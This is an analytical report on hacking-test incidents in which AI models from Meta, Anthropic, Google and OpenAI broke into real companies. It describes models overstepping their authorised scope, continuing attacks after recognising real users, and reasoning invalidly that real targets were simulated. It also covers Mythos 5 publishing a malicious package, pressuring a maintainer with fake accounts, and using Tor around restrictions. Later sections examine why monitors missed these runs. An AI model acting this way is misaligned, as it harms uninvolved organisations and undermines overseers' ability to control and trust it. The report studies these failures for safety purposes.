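Muse Spark's instructions are also unknown. Anthropic calls the prompt that said there was no internet access "our evaluation prompt", which suggests that Anthropic had at least some control over the wording. Meta's prompt may have been different. If it contained the same false assurance, the model had a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. If it prohibited internet use or limited attacks to certain machines, the model broke an explicit rule.

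## The view that the test set-up failed and the model did not

Muse Spark 1.1 could reach a real company because of the open connection. Irregular and some of its customers argue that the faulty set-up also explains most of what their models did next, because a model in a hacking test will attack whatever it identifies as the target. This argument is easiest to check when a developer has described the model's instructions and reasoning, but Meta has described neither.

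### The argument as its supporters put it

Irregular wrote that most of the problems it found came from internet access controls, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It did not think the name-collision case revealed "anything particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model", since the real site was easy for most leading models to exploit. It said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

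OpenAI said only that its own case "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape or a zero-day" (a previously unknown flaw). Anthropic defended its models' conduct, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure would mean that the model acted on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic conceded that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp, but argued that Claude had looked for ways to reach the flag, as these exercises train human specialists to do. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

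Some outside commentators agree. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, had called even OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that one misconfigured environment is a story about "supplier management", whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do.

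That contrast is incomplete, because a shared fault in the set-up explains why models from four developers could all get online, but not why all of them attacked what they found there. The exercise may have made an attack the obvious next step, as this view holds, or the models may share a tendency to attack. Irregular's reasoning has a similar gap. If most leading models can break into such a site, the break-in is weak evidence of any one model's ability, but the behaviour can still be a fault even if it is common.

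Put together, the argument has four premises:

- The tester told the model to break into a system.
- The model had been led to believe that everything within reach was simulated.
- It used basic methods.
- It pursued only the flag that the exercise called for.

On this view, the model was doing its job with false information that people had given it, and the remedy is to fix the test. The premises concern whether the model behaved acceptably given the information it had, except for the point about basic methods, which concerns how dangerous the model is.

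### How well the argument fits Meta's case

Muse Spark had almost certainly been told to attack something, since that is the purpose of a capture-the-flag exercise, but an instruction to attack one system is not permission to attack others. Irregular points out that its instructions never directed models to the real domain, which fits poorly with its view that the case revealed nothing notable about the models' behaviour.

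The claim about the model's beliefs is the hardest to apply to Meta. It rests on the false assurance that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models received about internet access. Anthropic's prompt also described the environment as a simulation, and Anthropic considers it arguably reasonable that its models then mistook real systems for simulated ones. There is no such evidence for Muse Spark, whose instructions are unpublished.

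The closest published text is a prompt that Meta wrote for its own capture-the-flag tests of the first Muse Spark. It appears in an appendix to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026. In the prompt, Meta forbids the model to search for solutions online or look up the challenge on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and warns that an anti-cheating system reviews every run. Meta does not say in the prompt that the environment is offline, and a ban on searching the web would be largely pointless if it were.

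Irregular used its own software and prompting methods when it tested the April model, so its prompt for Muse Spark 1.1 was probably different from Meta's and may have contained the same false assurance. If its instructions were similar to Meta's, the model received no false assurance, and the argument's main excuse for the attack would no longer hold.

Meta tested whether version 1.1 can tell a test from real use. Researchers showed the model 10,000 transcripts of its own earlier work and asked which of four stages each came from: real use, evaluation or one of two kinds of training. It answered correctly 66.5% of the time, where guessing would have scored 25%. It mistook evaluations for real use in 9% of cases and real use for evaluation in 1%.

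These results don't show that Muse Spark would have noticed a real target, because the experiment was too different from the hacking run. In the experiment, the model judged transcripts as an outside observer. During the hacking run, it would have been right to think it was in a test, but it had to work out whether one particular system belonged to that test. Even if it had recognised that the system was real, it might have carried on, as one of Anthropic's models did.

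Anthropic also reports that its models kept to the assigned task and never tried to copy themselves out of the test environment. Meta has made no comparable statement. EconoTimes reports that Muse Spark altered a website's database, but this does not establish whether it kept to its task. A model might change records to create a login for itself or to hide its activity, and the dishonest-employee exercise did ask models to avoid detection. It might also change records unrelated to the task. Only the transcript would show which of these happened.

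Anthropic was defending models with safety training, whereas Meta's tests of hacking ability used the helpful-only variant of Muse Spark 1.1, according to its July report. If the break-in happened during those tests, that would help Meta defend the version it sold. But it would also make it harder for Meta to use Anthropic's defence, because a model without safety training might have attacked a target even after identifying it as real.

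Meta's tests of the trained model's behavior gave mixed results. In one test, Muse Spark 1.1 worked as a coding agent on tasks that contained a hidden danger or a reckless instruction, and Meta scored it on avoiding harm and warning the user. It scored 90.7% when the user gave a single instruction and 35.3% in a smaller set of longer exchanges, the highest of the four models compared in both cases.

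In another test, AI models spent up to 12 turns trying to make Muse Spark break its rules. It violated the rule about following only legitimate instructions, which includes staying within its authorised scope, in about 14% of 36 scenarios. In the worst cases it usually refused several times and then complied late in the conversation, often after accepting a false claim of authorisation. The cases at Irregular also tended to go wrong late, but nobody was pressing the model to misbehave there. These results show that the trained model could overstep its limits, but not that it would attack a real company during a hacking test.

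### What Meta's hacking tests found

The July report is also the best evidence of what Muse Spark 1.1 could do. Meta places a model above its "high risk" threshold if the model's abilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophic outcome. For cybersecurity, Meta considers three such outcomes: the takeover of an entire network, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and large-scale fraud.

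The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts where there were any. Meta used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for comparison.

| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 40 public capture-the-flag exercises | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Meta's own selection | Solve 198 public and private capture-the-flag exercises | 72.0 | 89.9 | – |
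| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in open-source programs | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | – | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Irregular's short challenges | Carry out one step of an attack | 48.1 | 67.0 | – |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack across several machines | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough because developers test their models with different software. Muse Spark's ExploitGym score is also based on four hours per task, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

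Irregular itself ran its two sets on the April model. Meta then repeated them with a simpler agent and found no significant difference. The July report does not specify who ran them on version 1.1. If Meta ran them on its own machines, the break-in must have happened in other runs, because the faulty environment was Irregular's.

On Irregular's short challenges, the new model improved most at attacking networks, where its success rate rose from 51.7% to 91.7%. It did not improve at evading detection. In the long scenarios, it gained a first foothold in twice as many cases as the April model. In four of the ten, it went on to further machines or later stages of the attack, which the April model had never managed.

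Meta had rated the first Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as "moderate" based on its abilities alone, but version 1.1 needed safeguards to lower its risk from "high risk" to "moderate or lower". The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters around it, and monitoring for customers who persistently seek help with attacks. In one test, Meta combined 80 malicious requests with text designed to defeat a model's refusals. The protected version of Muse Spark complied with 2.8% of the requests, while three competing models complied with between 32% and 42%.

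All these safeguards are meant to stop a malicious customer. A test of raw ability leaves them out, so the lower rating doesn't measure the danger of the test itself. The threshold is also about catastrophes, and a break-in at one poorly protected company is much less serious. The model could therefore have hacked a company even if Meta had rated it correctly.

### How much skill the break-in took

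The companies describe the attacks as simple. Anthropic's models exploited weak passwords and parts of websites that did not require a login, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Irregular has said much the same about the poorly protected site in the name-collision case and about Meta's case. Willison (2026) thought the Anthropic incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

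Muse Spark's low scores on the harder tests also suggest that the real target was weak. If the model was working on one of the long scenarios at the time, the real system was probably easier to break into than the simulated one. The name-collision exercise fits this pattern, since Anthropic's model broke into the real site after struggling with the simulated target.

Even a technically simple attack can require persistence. Irregular's incidents often came hundreds of turns into a run, when a weaker model might have given up or lost track of the task. Muse Spark 1.1 is better at sustaining long runs than its predecessor, the April model. On Cybench, the April model stopped improving after about 300,000 output tokens, while version 1.1 kept solving more exercises up to about a million. It is unknown whether persistence mattered in Meta's case, because nobody has said how long the run lasted.

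Irregular treats the easy target as a reason not to read much into the incident. That is fair as a judgement of one model's ability, but it is worrying for people who run websites that most leading models can do the same. The models in the name-collision case went to the site because of its name, not because it was easy to break into.

We cannot tell from one site how many others are as exposed, and the public mostly hears about the sites where a model succeeded. In another of Anthropic's cases, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. This doesn't measure how many targets were vulnerable, but it shows that a model can search widely for a weak one without human help. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

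The simplicity of the attack therefore suggests that Muse Spark 1.1 is not an exceptional hacker, but it doesn't show that the model is harmless. Attackers don't need to defeat the best defences if they can find enough weak ones. Irregular thinks existing safeguards, properly applied, could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

### Whether the open connection distorted the test results

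If the environment was faulty, the scores it produced may be unreliable. The incidents at Irregular began months before Meta released the model, so the connection may have been open while Irregular collected results for the July report.

Internet access could have raised the scores, because a model can look up a technique, download a tool or find someone else's solution. In its April report, Meta found that the first Muse Spark had used published solutions in two capture-the-flag challenges, and Meta marked those answers as wrong. Irregular keeps its exercises private, which makes a ready-made solution unlikely, but general instructions and tools would still have been available.

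The connection could also have lowered the scores, because a model that leaves the simulation to attack a real site will not find the flag there. This effect was probably negligible, because there was fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations.

Meta has seen a set-up error spoil a test before. While it was developing its test for coding agents, a bug left part of a command in the prompts. The agents became suspicious, read the test's files and in some cases tried to work out how they would be graded. They showed awareness of being tested in about 30% of cases until Meta fixed the bug. Meta published an account of the episode as a warning that such errors "can invalidate safety evaluations".

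An error in Irregular's scores probably would not have changed the decision to release Muse Spark 1.1. If the scores were too high, Meta was more cautious than it needed to be. Scores that were slightly too low would probably have made little difference, because Meta had already adopted the "high risk" rating and added safeguards. Meta also had results from Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitGym, which Irregular did not design, and it judged the safeguards by separately testing whether the model refused harmful requests.

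The finding most at risk is that version 1.1 completed a CyScenarioBench scenario when its predecessor had completed none. It rests on a single successful run. If that run depended on internet access the model was not supposed to have, the improvement might disappear. Rerunning the scenarios in a sealed environment would help settle this.

Irregular, OpenAI and Anthropic do not discuss the effect on scores in their accounts of the incidents. Meta could hardly have discussed it in its July report because, according to Constantin, Irregular told the developers about the breaches only in late July. Meta therefore probably approved the release without knowing that the model had already broken into a real company.

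## The view that the models' conduct is itself a problem

Many critics fault the models for what they did with the connection, while agreeing that it should never have been open. They argue that a well-behaved agent should notice when a target is real and stop, whatever its instructions said about its surroundings. Anthropic has moved towards this position. In July it blamed its incidents mainly on the set-up, but in September it called its models' actions misaligned and wrote that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

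Whether the models' conduct is itself a problem depends on what each model wrote and did once it had signs that it had left the exercise. Anthropic has documented this in detail for several models, and Google has outlined it for Gemini. Meta has published nothing about it for Muse Spark.

### The charge against the models

Some commentators argued in early August that the failure of training mattered most. They thought Claude should have realised that it was attacking real systems and alerted Anthropic. By this standard, a model fails if it attacks a target it should know is real, even if the attack doesn't work.

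McKerchar, a security specialist, warned that permission to attack one target does not confine a model to that target, so an agent that a company aims at its own systems may attack the company's suppliers. PBS quoted Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, as saying that nobody should be surprised when an AI that chooses its own methods acts outside the intended scope. But the more predictable this behaviour is, the more responsibility falls on the people who set the goal.

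Senator Blunt Rochester's office put this view most harshly. Its letter of 7 August described the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" and referred to the models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorised internet access.

The word "efforts" is accurate for the OpenAI models that broke through a working barrier on the way to Hugging Face, but it describes the tests at Irregular poorly. Claude Opus 4.7's machine was online from the start. Two other Anthropic models took extra steps to get online, but Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt to escape. Meta and Irregular both say the set-up let Muse Spark through.

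The word "malicious" is also hard to support, since it implies an intention to harm. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done. It uses the word "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The senator added that the models had attacked "without specific tasking direction". Nobody had told them to attack those companies, but the tester had told every one of them to break into something. The senator wrote the letter before most of the detailed evidence came out, and allowed in one question that the test's design might have induced the behaviour.

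### Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued

The critics' clearest example is Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic later studied the most aggressive of the four runs. Soon after finding the site, the model noted that it was a real website. It then downloaded the email addresses of all the users, whom it described as real, deleted an account, and collected private chat histories. The attack ended when the site stopped responding.

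To find out how the model understood its situation, Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at various points and inserted questions. In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the system. Its favoured explanation was that the organisers of the exercise had made an arrangement with a real business. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

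When Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, only 1.5% of cases included unprompted questions in the model's reasoning about who owned the site or whether the model had permission.

Anthropic also changed what the model saw. Adding a record showing the company had existed for years made almost no difference to how often the model went on to read from or attack the site. Adding a notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate from 69% of replays to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were limited to reading data.

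Opus 4.7 therefore responded to evidence about whether it had permission and ignored evidence that its target was real. The critics tend to merge the two, but a real target is not in itself a reason to stop, since human security testers attack real systems every day with the owner's consent. Opus 4.7 did have a particular reason to ask about consent, because its instructions said there was no internet access and it was looking at a live website. It knew the instructions were wrong on this important point and still assumed they covered what it was doing.

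### Mythos 5 reasoned its way back into the simulation

In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

Early in the run, the model noticed signs in PyPI's protection against bots that it was on the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet it had reached was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections and because the systems showed a date in 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine.

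Mythos 5 then spent hundreds of steps trying to register an account, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought a human participant would have realized from the lengths it went to that this was no longer an exercise. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security companies that check new software. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model thought the companies' scanners were scripted characters in the exercise.

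In July Anthropic accepted the model's statements as a fair record of what the model believed. Anthropic withdrew that claim in September, after several experiments gave it reason to doubt the statements.

In one of these, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each reply the model had received from the outside systems, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

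Another experiment tracked Mythos 5's answers over time. Shortly after settling on the plan, the model acknowledged possible effects on real systems in as many as 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence that it was on the real internet had grown. When the model did admit some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it went back to claiming complete certainty that there was no risk, and in 7% it stopped or reduced its activity.

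The strongest evidence against the model comes from replays of the moment just before it committed to the plan. When the replays included clearer signs that the target was real, the share in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

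But the model wasn't wholly indifferent. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have been willing to continue on very weak evidence and to stop only when nearly certain.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a signal that they were real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

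### The same model in a British test

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a July hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), not Irregular. It tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test, to accept the change. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment, and separately asked it what it thought of the attack.

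With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

The researchers also found that many of Mythos 5's arguments were invalid. For instance, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument they identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, as one would expect if the model's reasoning was biased towards finding a reason to continue.

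### The models that stopped

An internal research model at Anthropic did eventually stop its attack. After its assigned target shut down, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, assumed the real machines it found belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's systems. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

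In July Anthropic called the model's stop the behaviour it most wanted to see. Because this model was the newest of the three, the company cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In replays published in September, Anthropic restarted the model from the point of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of cases, which makes the original stop look more like luck.

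A small chance of stopping can still add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, about 43% of runs would have stopped within a hundred actions. If the model's decisions were strongly correlated, many runs might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

However, the model's behavior did depend on its situation. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, but it always backed off when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real.

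Google's Gemini has the best record on the critics' test. It broke into three companies in May, and Sabin reports that it stopped as soon as it identified them as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says the model reportedly retrieved no information from them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said it had "acted appropriately", and the company gave the same reason for not disclosing the cases earlier.

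That verdict is generous, because Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and the owners had not consented to that either. The shared name also does not obviously explain why Gemini entered three companies, since the published reports describe one fictional company with one real namesake. Google has released no transcript, so outsiders cannot tell what made the model realise its mistake or how many earlier signs it had passed over. They also cannot tell whether it would stop again in a replay, the test that weakened the case for Anthropic's internal model.

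### Whether a misinformed model can be at fault

Defenders of the models reply that no agent can respect a boundary it was misinformed about. A model that trusted Anthropic's prompts would conclude that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

This defence works best for the start of each run and for models that never recognised the error. The best example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's January 2026 incident. It described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated victim in about 1%. It also tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so did not work. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, though it criticises the model for giving so little thought to possible harm.

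The defence is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and continued, and for Mythos 5, which considered that possibility and found reasons to reject it. The British case weakens it further. Anthropic confirms that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the published accounts do not mention the model being told otherwise, yet Mythos 5 still concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated. A false statement about internet access may have made such reasoning easier at Irregular, but Mythos 5 could evidently reach the same conclusion without one.

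Claude could not easily have alerted its developer, as some demand, because no person took part in these runs between the first instruction and the end. A model with doubts could only stop and explain itself in the record. To test the effect of an easy exit, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and gave it a command to do so. In every replay from the point where its target shut down, the model left within four turns. At least some of the bad conduct therefore depended on the lack of such an exit, which is a fault in the set-up.

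Training decisions also played a part. Anthropic trained two candidate versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks that were legitimately blocked, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without these tasks more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably made the model less well behaved. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of the model more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. That copy's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

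Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it suspects that models may learn from the simulated environments used in training to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the models have a real fault, and the people who trained them are responsible for it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside hacking tests. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues worry that a model's bad arguments can also persuade the systems that monitor it. Anthropic's figures support this concern. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

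### How far the cases can be compared

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, four models and four different exercises, and they became known because something had gone wrong. The incidents were not an experiment, so a difference between Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may reflect the exercise as much as the model. Anthropic made the same point in July, cautioning against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

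It has since put several models through the same simulated exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, by far the highest rate. The rates did not fall steadily from older models to newer ones. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it knew to be real, took such actions in 22% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

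Anthropic advises caution about the absolute figures, because an automated examiner was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The models were also right that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 did not write in any of the runs with severe harm that both the systems and the people were real. The simulation therefore did not reproduce the most troubling feature of the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model continued after it had recognised real users.

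Järviniemi and colleagues provide the best comparison between developers, though they tested no Meta models. In their replays, six of the seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested.

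Most of this evidence comes from organisations with something at stake. Anthropic was writing about its own products, and it benefits from a report that finds an older model worse than the ones it now sells. But it also retracted a more flattering account within six weeks, which makes the September report more credible. AISI, the British institute, is independent of the developers, but it ran the test that went wrong and could benefit from attention to the model's part in it. Even so, it maintains that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

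Outsiders can check one case, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript with some details removed. It has withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Web searches in early December 2026 found no published results.

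### What Muse Spark's transcript would have to show

No published information shows where Muse Spark falls within this range of conduct. Judging that would require its instructions, the point at which it first saw a sign that the target was real, and a record of what it wrote and did next. If it never considered that the company might be real, it would resemble the early Opus 4.6, and how much blame it deserved would depend on how strong the signs were. If it recognised that the company was real and carried on, it would resemble Opus 4.7. If it raised the possibility and explained it away, it would be close to Mythos 5.

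The order of events matters as much as the reasoning. The reported change to a website's database would be more serious if the model had already recognised that it was dealing with a real system. How the run ended also matters, since a model that decides to stop has behaved differently from one that loses its connection or runs out of time.

The transcript alone might still mislead, as Anthropic found when it took Mythos 5's statements at face value. Meta, or a reviewer with access to the model, would need to replay the run with altered evidence and see whether the model's actions changed. Meta's staff have reportedly reviewed the records of the model's actions, but the company has not released any of them or said whether it ran any replays.

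## The view that the laboratories and the tester supervised too little

Meta's staff reportedly reviewed the records of Muse Spark 1.1's actions, but apparently only after the break-in. Some security specialists ask why nobody was watching during the test. Their criticism applies whether or not the model behaved badly, since a person or program watching could have stopped the run.

### Who should have been watching

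Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps companies manage software vulnerabilities, blamed the developers. She told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behaviour and by the lack of real-time monitoring. She thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been testing agents long enough to have anticipated such incidents.

Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, held Irregular responsible. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, he responded to the firm's account of how hard its logs are to monitor: "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". He thought Irregular should have solved the problem before it began selling tests.

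Anthropic has partly agreed with both critics. In July, it wrote that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In late August, it admitted that its work on monitoring AI agents had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but usually ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

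None of the companies has published an agreement on who was supposed to watch the tests at Irregular. OpenAI promised in August to review how it sets expectations for monitoring and for when a tester must stop a run. This suggests that its existing arrangements were loose, though OpenAI did not say so. Meta has not said whether it could watch any of Muse Spark's run live.

The way the incidents were discovered supports the critics. No published account mentions an alarm at Irregular or at any of its customers. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It found suspicious runs that day and all three of its July incidents the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular alerted its other affected customers before the end of the month, according to Constantin. Muse Spark's break-in was therefore probably discovered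 because a competitor had searched its own transcripts for similar incidents, although neither Meta nor Irregular has described how Irregular found it.

There would have been time to intervene in Anthropic's cases, since Anthropic later reported that the runs took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.

### Irregular's reply

Irregular addressed monitoring in its August post, arguing that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity because the model's task is to attack. Models also try many different things, some unexpected. Existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of these legitimate attacks as problems, so a useful monitor would need information about how each exercise works. There is too much data for people to review it all. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

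Irregular added that most security tools protect an organisation from outsiders, or sometimes from its own staff. Few protect third parties from an automated attacker inside the organisation, which is roughly what a model in a hacking test becomes if its environment is open.

Anthropic's experiments confirm that ordinary filters would have helped little. Anthropic ran three of its cyber classifiers over the transcripts of its July incidents. All three triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. At that rate, 5,000 runs of 300 turns each would produce about 600,000 alerts, nearly all about attacks the tester had asked for.

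Anthropic also tried a filter from its coding tool, Claude Code, that checks for dangerous actions the user would not want. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the internal model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the filter had been instructed to allow. A filter with such instructions can therefore let a real attack through by treating it as part of the exercise.

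But these filters look for harmful behaviour, whereas Anthropic found its July incidents within two days by looking for signs of internet access. It later searched 481 million transcripts, first scanning for public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and web addresses. That left 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

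In August, Anthropic built a monitor that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and stops the action before it takes effect. It reports that such monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it ran the check, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitors would handle a new kind of failure. Searches for internet access can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that included the January break-in, which it found only in August while collecting material for METR.

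Irregular's haystack argument explains well why a general-purpose alarm would have failed, but it does less to justify the lack of an alarm designed for the one event that a sealed test must prevent.

### How rare the incidents were

Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 applies to a single run. The firm typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, so the overall chance of an incident is higher. If every run has the same chance *p* of an incident and the runs do not affect each other, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

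Anthropic's July figures give a lower rate, six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The table applies the formula to both rates. The 50,000 runs in the last column could be ten test rounds of 5,000 runs each.

| Assumed rate | 5,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 23,500 | 19% | 35% | 88% |

These percentages are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened at Irregular. The figure of "fewer than" one in 10,000 is an upper limit. Irregular's rate is also a share of its advanced simulations for all customers, while Anthropic's is a share of its own cybersecurity runs in which Claude could have got online. Anthropic's seventh known run, from January, was not among the 141,006, so it cannot simply be added to the six.

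The runs were also not independent, since four of Anthropic's six came from the same exercise. For a given average rate of incidents, such clustering makes a batch of tests less likely to contain any, but a batch that contains one is more likely to contain several.

It would be more useful to know the share of runs with an open connection in which the model attacked an outsider, but nobody has published that figure for Irregular's tests. If many of the runs in these totals were properly sealed, or used exercises that gave the model no reason to look elsewhere, the rate in the faulty exercises was higher than the average. Meta's July report covers only 200 runs on Irregular's long scenarios. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of an incident in 200 runs is about 2%. This is weak evidence that Irregular either ran Muse Spark many more times than that or used an exercise with a higher rate,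 but a single incident is not enough to tell.

Anthropic's practice of reviewing a sample of runs was a poor safeguard because the bad runs were so rare. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a 1% sample about a 6% chance. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise the problem. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were.

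By the same arithmetic, rarity is a weaker defence, because a tester that runs thousands of simulations at a time for several customers should expect a one-in-10,000 event sooner or later.

### Whether network traffic was the easier signal

A sealed environment needs only one outside connection, to the AI model, which usually runs on its developer's computers. Any other outbound connection means that the seal has failed. A monitor at the edge of the network could therefore raise the alarm as soon as the model opens a web page, before any attack begins. It would not have to judge whether an attack is legitimate or whether the model believes it is in a simulation.

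Irregular's post does not explain why nobody noticed such connections. Accounts conflict on how the connection came to be open, but one possibility is that Irregular's environment normally allowed internet access. Outbound traffic would then have looked routine, and an alarm would have helped only if someone had configured it to flag such traffic during these particular tests, which were supposed to be offline.

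The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best available comparison, because network monitoring did catch it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks, beginning on 25 July. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

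On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Mythos 5 had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

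By then the models had been active for up to three days. Mythos 5 had left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages, so one bad run made others more likely. A monitor that ended the first run might have prevented this. The institute credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the malicious code, and concedes that the difference between failure and success was small in several cases.

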